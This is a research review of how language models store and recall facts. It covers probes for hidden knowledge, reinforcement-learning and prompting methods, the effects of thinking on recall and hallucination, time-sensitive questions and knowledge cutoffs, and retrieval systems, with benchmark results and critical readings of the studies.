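One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers in the example are correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four are wrong, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma 2 was to write them put the correct answer first in three pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

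A model has hidden knowledge, in this sense, if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one. The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four types of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 to 57% higher for Gemma 2. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the official answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

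Knowledge hidden this deeply is hard to use. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Always including the official answer among the candidates would have raised it to 32.0%, but that requires an answer key.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) question how much such probes reveal. They asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half were false. A probe distinguished the true conclusions from the false ones almost perfectly. But the model's own output probabilities did nearly as well, because the probability of "yes" exceeded that of "no" by more when the conclusion was true. Changing the cut-off between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without using its internal activity.

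This fault can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because they compared candidate answers to the same question. A constant bias towards "True" would raise all the scores and leave the ranking unchanged. Villuri and colleagues also raise a more general concern. When models wrote out their conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Gekhman and colleagues used short names, for which such features carry less information. Villuri and colleagues tested logic, not factual recall, so it is unclear how far their criticism applies to recall.

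Probes can also detect doubt instead of knowledge. For names that OLMo 2 had seen once, Ye and colleagues report a probe score of 84%, compared with 54% accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model's answers. They interpret the difference as knowledge that the model stores but fails to express. But their probe measures how well internal activity separates right answers from wrong ones, and as Gekhman and colleagues point out, a model can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. *Inside-Out* is more convincing because it uses a better test, which is to rank all the candidate answers to the same question.

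### Training a model to recall

If models store facts that they don't produce, training should be able to make those facts easier to recall without teaching new ones. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with reinforcement learning, which has a model generate answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Training rewarded only correct short answers, and the prompt told the model not to reason first. The researchers removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training questions.

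Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, from 63.5% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 23.5% to 31.4% on PopQA. Two other model families showed similar gains. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, a much larger model, improved from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Training Llama to imitate the correct answers left its Natural Questions score at 29.5%, so learning the expected style of answer probably doesn't explain the improvement.

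Some of the measured gain may still come from the grading. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers compared 200 of its marks with human marks. The model never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it agreed with them on 89% of answers before training and 95% afterwards, so it must have rejected more correct answers before training. If that small sample is representative, this could account for about 6 points of the 16-point gain on Natural Questions.

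Training mostly took correct answers that the model rarely gave and made them its most likely answers. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among questions the model had initially got wrong, training fixed about half of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6% to 13% of those with none. After training, one or two attempts succeeded about as often as 16 or 32 had before. With 256 attempts, the original models nearly caught up with the trained ones.

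SimpleQA was the exception. Llama's score fell from 5.4% to 4.7%, and the other models' scores barely changed. Yang and colleagues explain that the models answered correctly so rarely that training had almost nothing to reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because SimpleQA accuracy also barely improved when models were trained on questions they often answered correctly. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained models to reason about what they knew by rewarding correct answers on TriviaQA. Accuracy rose by 9.9% on TriviaQA and 4.2% on Natural Questions, but only 0.6% on SimpleQA. The models may not have stored most of the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests.

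*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) provides similar evidence. Training two Qwen3 models on one set of facts helped them recall other facts that were common in training data but that they couldn't previously produce.

### Which errors better elicitation could fix

By WikiProfile's definitions, GPT-5 had encoded 88% of the facts it failed to recall directly. Counting only direct questions lowers this to about 78%. The share would fall to about 54% if GPT-5 had inferred 5% of all the facts from the article's text and couldn't recall them otherwise. For a leading model and facts from Wikipedia, more than half of the failures, and perhaps three-quarters, seem to involve stored facts.

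These stored facts are disproportionately ones from little-read pages and ones asked about in the unusual direction. When models with a few billion parameters fail, it is still mostly because they haven't stored the fact. The same is probably true of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions as obscure as SimpleQA's.

These shares are an upper limit on what any elicitation method could recover, and rewording a prompt seems to recover very little. The prompts in the encoding tests do much better because they supply the paragraph that leads up to the fact. But a user who has that paragraph can usually find the answer a few words further on, so the method is useful only if the model can write a good enough substitute for the paragraph.

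## Can prompting or longer thinking bring stored facts out?

A user who doesn't have the paragraph that leads up to a fact can ask the model to write one. Researchers tried several versions of this in 2022 and 2023, before models routinely reasoned without being asked.

### Reciting a passage first

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, explain the idea with a student who has to give the tenth decimal of π in an exam. Hardly any textbook contains the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but many print the number as 3.1415926535. A student who has memorised those digits can write them out and count. In the same way, a model may have read a fact often in ordinary prose but never as the answer to a question, so it may do better if it writes the prose first. The method, called recitation, works like this:

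1. The prompt shows the model five questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. The model then writes its own passage for a new question.
2. The model answers the question with its passage in the prompt.
3. It repeats both steps with 20 different passages, and the most common answer wins.

When a question combines several facts, the model writes one passage for each. For example, when asked which city has the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company, it first wrote about the family's stake in the Oberoi Group and then about the group's head office in New Delhi.

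The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an official one. HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts, is used here without its passages.

| Model | Natural Questions, direct | Natural Questions, recitation | TriviaQA, direct | TriviaQA, recitation | HotpotQA, chain of thought | HotpotQA, recitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62B | 25.8 | 28.7 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
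| UL2, 20B | 10.2 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 53.4 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| OPT, 30B | 15.0 | 17.8 | 45.9 | 49.0 | 16.9 | 17.8 |
| Codex | 31.5 | 35.8 | 81.8 | 83.5 | 34.4 | 37.1 |

The gains on the first two tests may come from voting rather than better recall, because recitation had 20 votes while the direct answers were single attempts. For TriviaQA, the researchers' error analysis separates the two effects. UL2's answers from individual passages were right 45.7% of the time, which is worse than its direct answers, and the same was true of OPT (42.6%). Voting therefore accounts for the whole gain on that test. The HotpotQA comparison is fairer because chain of thought also had 20 votes, and recitation still beat it by 0.9 to 2.7 points.

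The models' own passages also helped much less than real ones. When Sun and colleagues gave the models the passage that annotators had marked as answering each Natural Questions item, UL2 scored 41.0% and Codex 49.3%. The models' own passages closed about 13% of the gap between answering with no passage and answering with the annotated one for UL2, and about 25% for Codex.

Su, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, used nearly the same procedure with a much larger model (530 billion parameters). Its TriviaQA score rose from 55.3% to 68.6% when it wrote eight passages and the final answer was chosen by voting among the resulting answers. With a single passage it scored 56.3%, so about 12 of the 13 points came from adding more passages and voting. A single passage helped more on Natural Questions, raising the score from 23.0% to 29.5%,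 while eight passages with voting raised it to 42.0%. These figures don't show how much voting would have helped without any passages.

The worked examples may also have given the model outside information. They were the ten training questions most similar to the new one, each with a passage from Wikipedia. Su and colleagues intended them only as examples, but when the model answered from the closest of these passages, it scored 58.1% on TriviaQA, slightly better than when it used a passage it had written itself.

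### Listing what a question could mean

Query refinement is a related method for questions that need a longer answer. A model asked when the first car was made in America could reasonably say 1871, for a steam-powered carriage, or 1893, for a petrol car. In *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering*, Amplayo, Webster and colleagues (2022) had models list such interpretations with a short answer to each, then write a paragraph that covered them all.

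Each paragraph's score depended on whether a separate reading model could use it to answer the different versions of the question. The largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, scored 18.6 with randomly chosen worked examples, 22.9 with well-chosen examples and no list, and 25.3 with the full method, so the list added only 2.4 points. For InstructGPT-3, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, the full method lowered the score from 25.0 to 23.4.

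Part of the difficulty was guessing which interpretations the test's writers intended. When the prompt revealed how they had divided each question, a combined score for content and style rose from 29.6 to 38.4. Query refinement therefore seems to help mostly with deciding what to answer, and there is little sign that it brings out facts the model couldn't otherwise recall.

Reasoning models now do much of this unprompted, so the more useful question today is what a model's own thinking does for recall.

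### Thinking on and off in the same model

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 template questions, such as who wrote a given book. Each model answered every question 100 times in each mode, without web search.

Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both tests, and the gap between thinking and not thinking often widened as k grew. On SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k at some values of k. If thinking only raised the probability of answers that were already fairly likely, the gap should have closed with more attempts, because the model would eventually have produced the same answers without thinking. The gap closed in roughly this way in the reinforcement learning experiments of Yang and colleagues. Its persistence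 here suggests that thinking lets the model give some correct answers that it almost never gives otherwise.

Breaking hard questions into steps doesn't seem to explain the gain. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps did not benefit more than the others, but there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

### More computation

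One possible explanation is that thinking gives the model more computation before it answers. A language model performs a fixed set of calculations for each token, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones. Extra tokens might therefore help even if they are meaningless.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The share of correct single answers rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the template questions. Using the phrase only once worked less well, so the improvement wasn't just due to putting the model in thinking mode.

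In one example, the question was what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. In its thinking, the model only restated the question and planned a search. It also answered 2018 with the repeated phrase, but gave a wrong answer with the single phrase.

Real thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of the same questions. On this rough comparison, meaningless text produced most of the improvement in single answers. It never matched real thinking across the whole range of pass@k, so the content of the thinking may matter most for answers the model rarely gives.

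On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Real thinking may not have the same limit, because a phrase repeated thousands of times is unlike normal thinking.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports similar effects in other models. When the task was to recall two numbers and add them, 50 dots after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the model didn't yet have the question to work on. These tasks include a calculation, so they are weaker evidence about recall alone.

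### Related facts

The other explanation, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. To test it, they extracted the facts Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned while thinking, then removed anything already in the question and any statement that gave away the answer. They put the remaining facts in the prompt and had the model answer with thinking off.

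This short list recovered most of the pass@k benefit of thinking. Meaningless text of the same length did much worse, so the extra computation can't explain the result. On the template questions, the list worked as well as the full original thinking.

For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. With thinking off, it also answered correctly when the prompt listed the kings without identifying Birendra as the tenth. When filler of the same length replaced the list, it named the seventh king. The model probably learned the kings as a sequence, much as the student who writes out the digits of π learned the digits.

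A list could also help by hinting at the answer if it happened to mention it. The researchers checked this by removing every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank but was still much larger than that of the filler.

### When the recalled facts are wrong

The facts a model recalls while thinking may be invented. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check each one. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the recalled facts were right, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

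Much of this difference is probably because hard questions lead to both invented facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, plotting the success rate of attempts with invented facts against that of attempts without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean that invented facts made no difference. This evidence isn't decisive, because some of the rates come from as few as ten attempts. Random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line, so the slope could be below 1 even if invented facts made no difference.

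Another result suggests that the effect is real but modest. Selecting only attempts that mentioned facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and selecting only those whose facts were all correct would raise it to 31.3%. The second step adds about one point, far less than the 15-point gap between the two groups of attempts. It also requires a search tool to check the facts, and the same tool could be used to look up the answer directly.

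Thinking can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3 models' answers to TriviaQA questions with thinking on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.7% of the questions and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 7.5%. The net gain fell from 6.9 percentage points for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) to about 4 for those with 8 billion or more. Some changes in both directions may be ordinary variation between attempts.

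When thinking made an answer wrong, the text often contained phrases such as "Wait, no, maybe that's not right". The model had evidently been able to produce the correct answer but abandoned it while thinking. Wang and colleagues propose a training method that rewards thinking only to the extent that it improves on the same model's direct answers.

### Thinking for longer

If some thinking helps recall, more might help further. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 14 reasoning models with three sets of questions: SimpleQA, another based on common searches, and FRAMES, whose questions usually combine several facts. For some models, they raised a setting for effort or for the number of thinking tokens. For others, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking.

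Accuracy barely changed for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting but scored almost the same on all three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points when its thinking nearly tripled in length. GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES when effort rose from low to medium, but did not improve further at high effort.

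The two Gemini 2.5 models were an exception. On SimpleQA, they gained more than 6 points when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut their thinking short. A further increase to 2,048 tokens didn't help.

Many models gave more wrong answers when they thought for longer. The hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new hallucinations were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Only about 5% replaced correct answers, so the extra thinking mainly made the model guess more often.

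Two models hallucinated less when they thought for longer, mostly because they more often declined to answer. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong, it declined to answer 93.1% and answered the rest correctly.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that longer thinking encourages confirmation bias, in which a model invents support for its first guess. In one example, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the thinking at low effort, but 17% of the way through at high effort. Because the thinking was more than eight times as long at high effort, the wrong answer still typically appeared after more tokens. The model then had much more text in which to repeat and defend the guess, which fits their explanation.

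Longer thinking doesn't increase hallucinations on every test. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but that a larger thinking budget did not make this worse. On this benchmark, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low.

### How both results can be right

*Thinking to Recall* compared thinking with no thinking and found that thinking substantially improves recall. The 14-model study mostly compared some thinking with more, and found that more thinking does little. Zhao and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison of thinking on and off, with results much closer to those of *Thinking to Recall*. The table shows their SimpleQA results as percentages. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, give the share of attempted questions that each model got right.

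| Model | Correct, off | Correct, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on | Correct when attempted, off | Correct when attempted, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 | 45 | 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 | 15 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 | 30 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 | 38 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 | 5 | 10 |
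| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 33.1 | 8 | 9 |

Thinking for an average of 477 tokens doubled GPT-5's accuracy and reduced its wrong answers. With ten times as many tokens, GPT-5 stayed at about 52% on a score that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions, so most of the benefit came from the first few hundred tokens. The benefit in the filler experiment also levelled off.

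The other models benefited less clearly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave many more correct answers with thinking on, but it also attempted far more questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted was about the same. Most of its gain on this test could come from declining fewer questions. On SimpleQA Verified, where it already scored 20.6% without thinking, thinking added about 7 points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect on recall.

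The Qwen3 models gained nothing in accuracy on SimpleQA, although the 8-billion-parameter one gained about 4 points on the easier TriviaQA. We would expect this from the theorem on rewording if small models haven't stored most of SimpleQA's obscure facts. Thinking can help a lot when models have stored the facts. Calderon and colleagues report that it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For the largest Gemma 3 model, which reasoned only when prompted, the figure works out at about 21%.

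The studies also measure success differently. Suppose thinking raises the chance of a correct answer to some question from 0.1% to 2% per attempt. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer (pass@100) rises from about 10% to 87%, but someone who asks once will hardly notice a difference. The summary measure that Gekhman and colleagues use for several of their comparisons gives pass@100 a hundred times the weight of success in a single attempt, and puts more than half of its weight on results from 71 or more attempts. It is a good measure of what a model could recall, but not of how much thinking helps an ordinary user.

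Voting can't recover answers this rare, because a correct answer that appears in 2% of attempts will usually lose to a common mistake. When Zhao and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about 4 points on SimpleQA, but the other four models gained about 1 point or less. Hallucination rates fell for all five, mainly because the models declined to answer more often. The accuracy gains were much smaller than those voting appeared to bring in the recitation and context generation experiments. The older models in those experiments answered every question with a passage that varied between attempts, so their errors may have been easier to outvote.

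### Asking a reasoning model to think step by step

Prompt wording can still improve a reasoning model's recall slightly. Ma and Hewitt added the phrase "think step-by-step" to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions for four models that reasoned by default. Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by an average of 0.8 points, and four of the gains were statistically significant. GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, and GPT-5.2 gained 0.7 and 1.1.

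They conclude that models don't reason about their own knowledge as well as they could, because developers train them to reason mostly on maths and programming. As evidence, they report that the same phrase didn't help with competition maths. That was true of the three open models, whose maths scores fell slightly, but GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 points, about as much as on recall. The training results described earlier support this conclusion better.

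The phrase had a much smaller effect than thinking itself. When Ma and Hewitt prevented the three open models from thinking, accuracy on the two tests fell by an average of 6.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B lost 15 points on TriviaQA, even though its thinking had averaged only 94 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

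## What changes when the answer depends on the date?

A model can get a time-sensitive question wrong in three ways, any of which could happen when it is asked who is in Oasis today.

First, the answer may have changed after the training cutoff. The Gallagher brothers announced Oasis's reunion in August 2024, so the answer from a model whose training data ended that June would be that the band had split up in 2009. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this error stale recall and distinguishes it from confabulation, where the answer was never right.

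Second, the answer may have changed before the training cutoff, leaving the model with several stored answers. If a model is trained in 2026, its data covers every Oasis line-up, but people have had longer to write about the older ones, so the model may be more likely to name one of those.

Third, the question may not state its date. "Today" means the day the user asks, which the model can't work out from its parameters. Other questions don't mention time at all. The guitarists in Oasis, for instance, were Noel Gallagher and Paul Arthurs in 1994, but Noel Gallagher and Gem Archer in 2005.

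Under the theorem on rewording, no prompt can answer the question in the first case without supplying new information, because the event happened too late to affect the parameters. The model can still guess, and an old answer is sometimes right again. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *FreshLLMs* that *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was also the latest winner when they wrote, so a model trained in 2021 could have named it without knowing about the later award.

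A model can also be wrong if it guesses an event's outcome from earlier reports. In August 2026, AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Oasis reportedly set to reunite for Rock and Roll Hall of Fame* that the Gallagher brothers hoped to bring the classic line-up together for the band's induction. Rapp (2026) reported in *Oasis Receives Rock Hall of Fame Induction* that no members attended the ceremony on 14 November.

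In the other two cases, naming the date can help even though it adds no information about the band. The model can use the date to choose the stored answer the user wants, if it also learned when each answer was true.

### Asking for a particular year

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested language models on about 20,000 questions whose answers change over time. GPT-4 wrote the questions from dated Wikipedia tables, and each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Replies were scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the official answer for a given year. Llama 2's training data runs to September 2022, but its replies best matched the official answers for 2019.

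The researchers then tried to make the 70-billion-parameter version give answers that were correct for 2022. One method added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five worked examples that had 2022 answers. Two others trained the model further, without mentioning a date in the questions.

| Method | F1 against 2022 answers | F1 against the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|
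| No date, examples about unchanging facts | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt naming 2022 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Training on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Training on the latest answer the model knew | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The prompt raised the 2022 score by 10.2 points, or 59%, a large gain for a closed-book test. The score against the best-matching year barely changed, so the prompt seems to have shifted the model from older answers to newer ones without bringing out more knowledge overall. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the date from that of the new examples. The best-match score is also generous, because a typical test question had about 17 acceptable answers.

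Training worked about as well as prompting, and learning the test's format doesn't explain its effect. When Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues trained the model on answers from random years, its replies generally didn't move towards the present. Training the model on Natural Questions moved its replies towards 2017.

Telling a model to answer as of a past date doesn't remove its knowledge of what happened later. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. When they told GPT-5 to predict each figure as if it were the end of the previous month, the share of replies that described the outcome as already known fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

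These results are compatible because the right answer in *Set the Clock* depended on the year, while the financial questions already named a month and so had only one right answer. There, the instruction could change only how GPT-5 described its own knowledge.

### Announced and effective cutoffs

A model's announced cutoff is a poor guide to how recent its knowledge is. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version the model matches most closely. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well models predicted the text of each version.

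The training data for one open model, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions of Wikipedia pages from around mid-2019. Web crawls contain many old copies of these pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. Over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in the training data came from before 2023.

The effective cutoffs of models trained on the Pile did match the date of its Wikipedia copy, March 2020. The Pile's developers had deliberately included that copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained without the repeats, its effective cutoff was earlier. This supports the explanation that a model's knowledge follows the version of a text that appears most often in its training data, not the newest one.

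To find cutoffs in models' knowledge of news, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models about 1,713 unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which scores dropped. Grok-4's score dropped in late 2024, in line with its announced cutoff of November 2024. The score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped in September 2023, ten months before its announced cutoff. Asking the models for their cutoffs didn't help. Grok-4 gave November 2023 and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, both well before their scores dropped.

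Claude Sonnet 4's score fell in two steps, from 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93 in February 2023, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's later training used less data. But Claude declined 47% of the questions between those dates, up from 29% before. If declined questions scored zero, its average on the questions it answered was about 1.75 in both periods. It may have declined more often because it knew less, or because training had made it more cautious about recent events.

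The effective cutoff also depends on the kind of fact. For Llama 3.3, the news questions indicate a cutoff of October 2023, close to the announced December 2023. But on Qian and colleagues' financial questions, it did no better than guessing for dates after mid-2021. This is probably because far more web pages mention a major news event than a particular month's exchange rate.

*LibEvoBench* (2026) found a similar decline when it tested models on code libraries. Scores on the parts that had changed fell by 4.8 points across releases before the training cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, while scores on the unchanged parts didn't fall. The paper attributes the decline to how much code using each version existed by the time of training.

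Some developers now distinguish between the date a model's training data ends and the date up to which its knowledge is most reliable. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives both for each model, and lists July 2025 and January 2025 respectively for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stated cutoffs can also be too early, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events up to a few months later.

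### RealTime QA and FreshQA

Two benchmarks from 2022 and 2023 test how well systems answer questions about current events. *RealTime QA*, which Arora and colleagues adapted for their experiments, used about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from news quizzes by CNN, *The Week* and *USA Today*. The organisers published them every Saturday with a set of search results, and systems had a week to answer.

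Over the first year, GPT-3 answered 44.9% of 1,470 questions correctly from memory. With five news articles from a Google search in the prompt, it answered 66.5% correctly. With passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it answered 43.9% correctly, so retrieval helped only when the text was recent enough. People using Google answered 96.7% of a sample correctly.

Stating the date had mixed effects. In the first six weeks, adding the date to the question lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 45.8% to 39.7% when it answered from memory, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such a recent date in training. When the prompt included articles, dating both the question and the articles raised accuracy from 65.9% to 69.3%. But when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, the dates lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 59.8%. With about 180 questions, each of these differences amounts to between three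 and eleven answers.

FreshQA, a benchmark from Vu and colleagues, has 600 questions written by researchers and freelancers. A quarter have answers that never change, a quarter have answers that change over several years, a quarter have answers that change within about a year, and the rest have false premises. One false-premise question asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play. The maintainers set a date for reviewing each answer and excluded questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week.

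The table shows the percentage of answers with no false or outdated statements in April 2023. For the middle column, the researchers searched Google for each question and gave GPT-4 the dated results, with the newest last.

| Question type | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results | Google's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 64.3 | 94.4 | 68.3 |
| Changes slowly | 4.0 | 77.6 | 46.4 |
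| Changes fast | 12.0 | 59.2 | 32.0 |
| False premise | 33.9 | 71.0 | 11.3 |
| All | 28.6 | 75.6 | 39.6 |

The strict marking explains part of the overall gain. GPT-4's answers often included a warning that the information might be out of date, and these answers earned credit only if the fact clearly hadn't changed. When the researchers judged only the main answer, the gain fell from 47 points to 31.

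Questions about fast-changing facts remained the hardest type even with search. GPT-4 scored 40.0% on them with one search result and 60.8% with fifteen, probably because fifteen results are more likely to include the newest page.

Questions with false premises are difficult for a different reason. A search engine looks for pages that match the question, including its mistake. Self-Ask, a method that breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for each, lowered GPT-3.5's score on these questions from 25.8% to 12.9%. Telling a model to check the premise first can help, but it can also lower the score on valid questions. With search results in the prompt, this instruction raised GPT-4's score on false-premise questions from 71.0% to 77.4% and lowered its score on valid ones by about 3 points. GPT-3.5's score rose from 36.3% to 59.7% on false-premise questions and fell from 62.5% to 27.1%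 on valid ones.

Answer keys also go out of date, so *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) stores a short program with each question instead of an answer. The program looks up the correct answer on a website on the day of the test.

### Stale pages and stale memory in newer models

Newer models still need up-to-date sources. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.1 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 115 questions about law that had changed after their cutoffs. Without search, the models did worst on legal reasoning and applying the right version of the law, where ChatGPT scored about 0.2 out of 1 and Claude about 0.1. Web search raised scores to between 0.25 and 0.67, and retrieval from a curated collection of laws raised them to between 0.78 and 0.88. Web search may have done worse partly because pages about earlier versions of a law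 often stay online.

*RealTime QA* gives an example of a model misled by outdated pages. In July 2022, a quiz asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The expected answer was Boris Johnson (who was in fact head of government). The search returned articles from 2021 about Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, and GPT-3 answered "Andrew Cuomo". The articles had dates on them, but the model didn't take into account that they were from the previous year. Similarly, a search for what Noel Gallagher said at the Hall of Fame ceremony might return the August report, which makes the question's false premise look plausible.

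A recent page can also lead to a wrong answer. Rapp's November article lists all eight Oasis musicians that the Hall of Fame inducted, including three who are no longer in the band. A model asked who is in Oasis today could easily give all eight names.

Models are much worse at spotting a false passage about an event after their cutoff, because they have little to check it against. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models short passages about news events, some true and some with a planted error, and told them to settle any conflict by giving the answer they believed. GPT-5.1 repeated the planted error for 43% of events before its cutoff and 92% of events after it. With true passages about the later events, it answered 87% correctly.

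A model's memory of events before its cutoff helps it resist false pages, but it could also lead the model to reject a true page that is newer than its memory. A model that remembers Oasis as a former band might treat an article about its current members as a mistake. Lai and Huang's results don't show how often this happens, because questions about new events seldom have an older answer that conflicts with the page. Giving the model today's date and the page's date should help it recognise that its own answer is older.

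A model may also fail to detect that a question depends on the date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required intervention. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model answered from older, less protective US standards, without warning that its information might be out of date. The question didn't mention time, so a system that searches only when a question contains words like "today" or "the latest" would not have searched.

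## How much of the gap does retrieval close?

Once a system decides to search, it has to find the right few sentences, possibly among billions, and the model then has to read them correctly.

### From question to passage

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a very large retrieval system with a simple design. If someone asked such a system where Oasis played its first show, it would work like this:

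1. Before any question arrives, the system splits its documents into passages, so that the model doesn't have to read a whole book to find one sentence. Lyu and colleagues cut 639 million web pages, textbooks, papers and forum posts into 1.9 billion passages of up to 256 words.
2. It builds an index that makes the passages searchable. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. A dense index stores each passage as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A smaller model called an encoder computes the vectors, and texts with similar meanings get similar ones.
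3. It turns the question into a query. The query can be the question itself or something shorter, such as "Oasis first gig venue".
4. It ranks the passages. BM25, the standard keyword method, favours passages that contain the query's words, especially the rare ones. A dense method scores each passage p against the query q by multiplying their vectors number by number and adding up the results: score(q, p) = E(q) · E(p), where E is the encoder.
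5. It places the best passages in the prompt with the question. Lyu and colleagues used three or ten, with the best one closest to the question.
6. The model reads the passages and answers.

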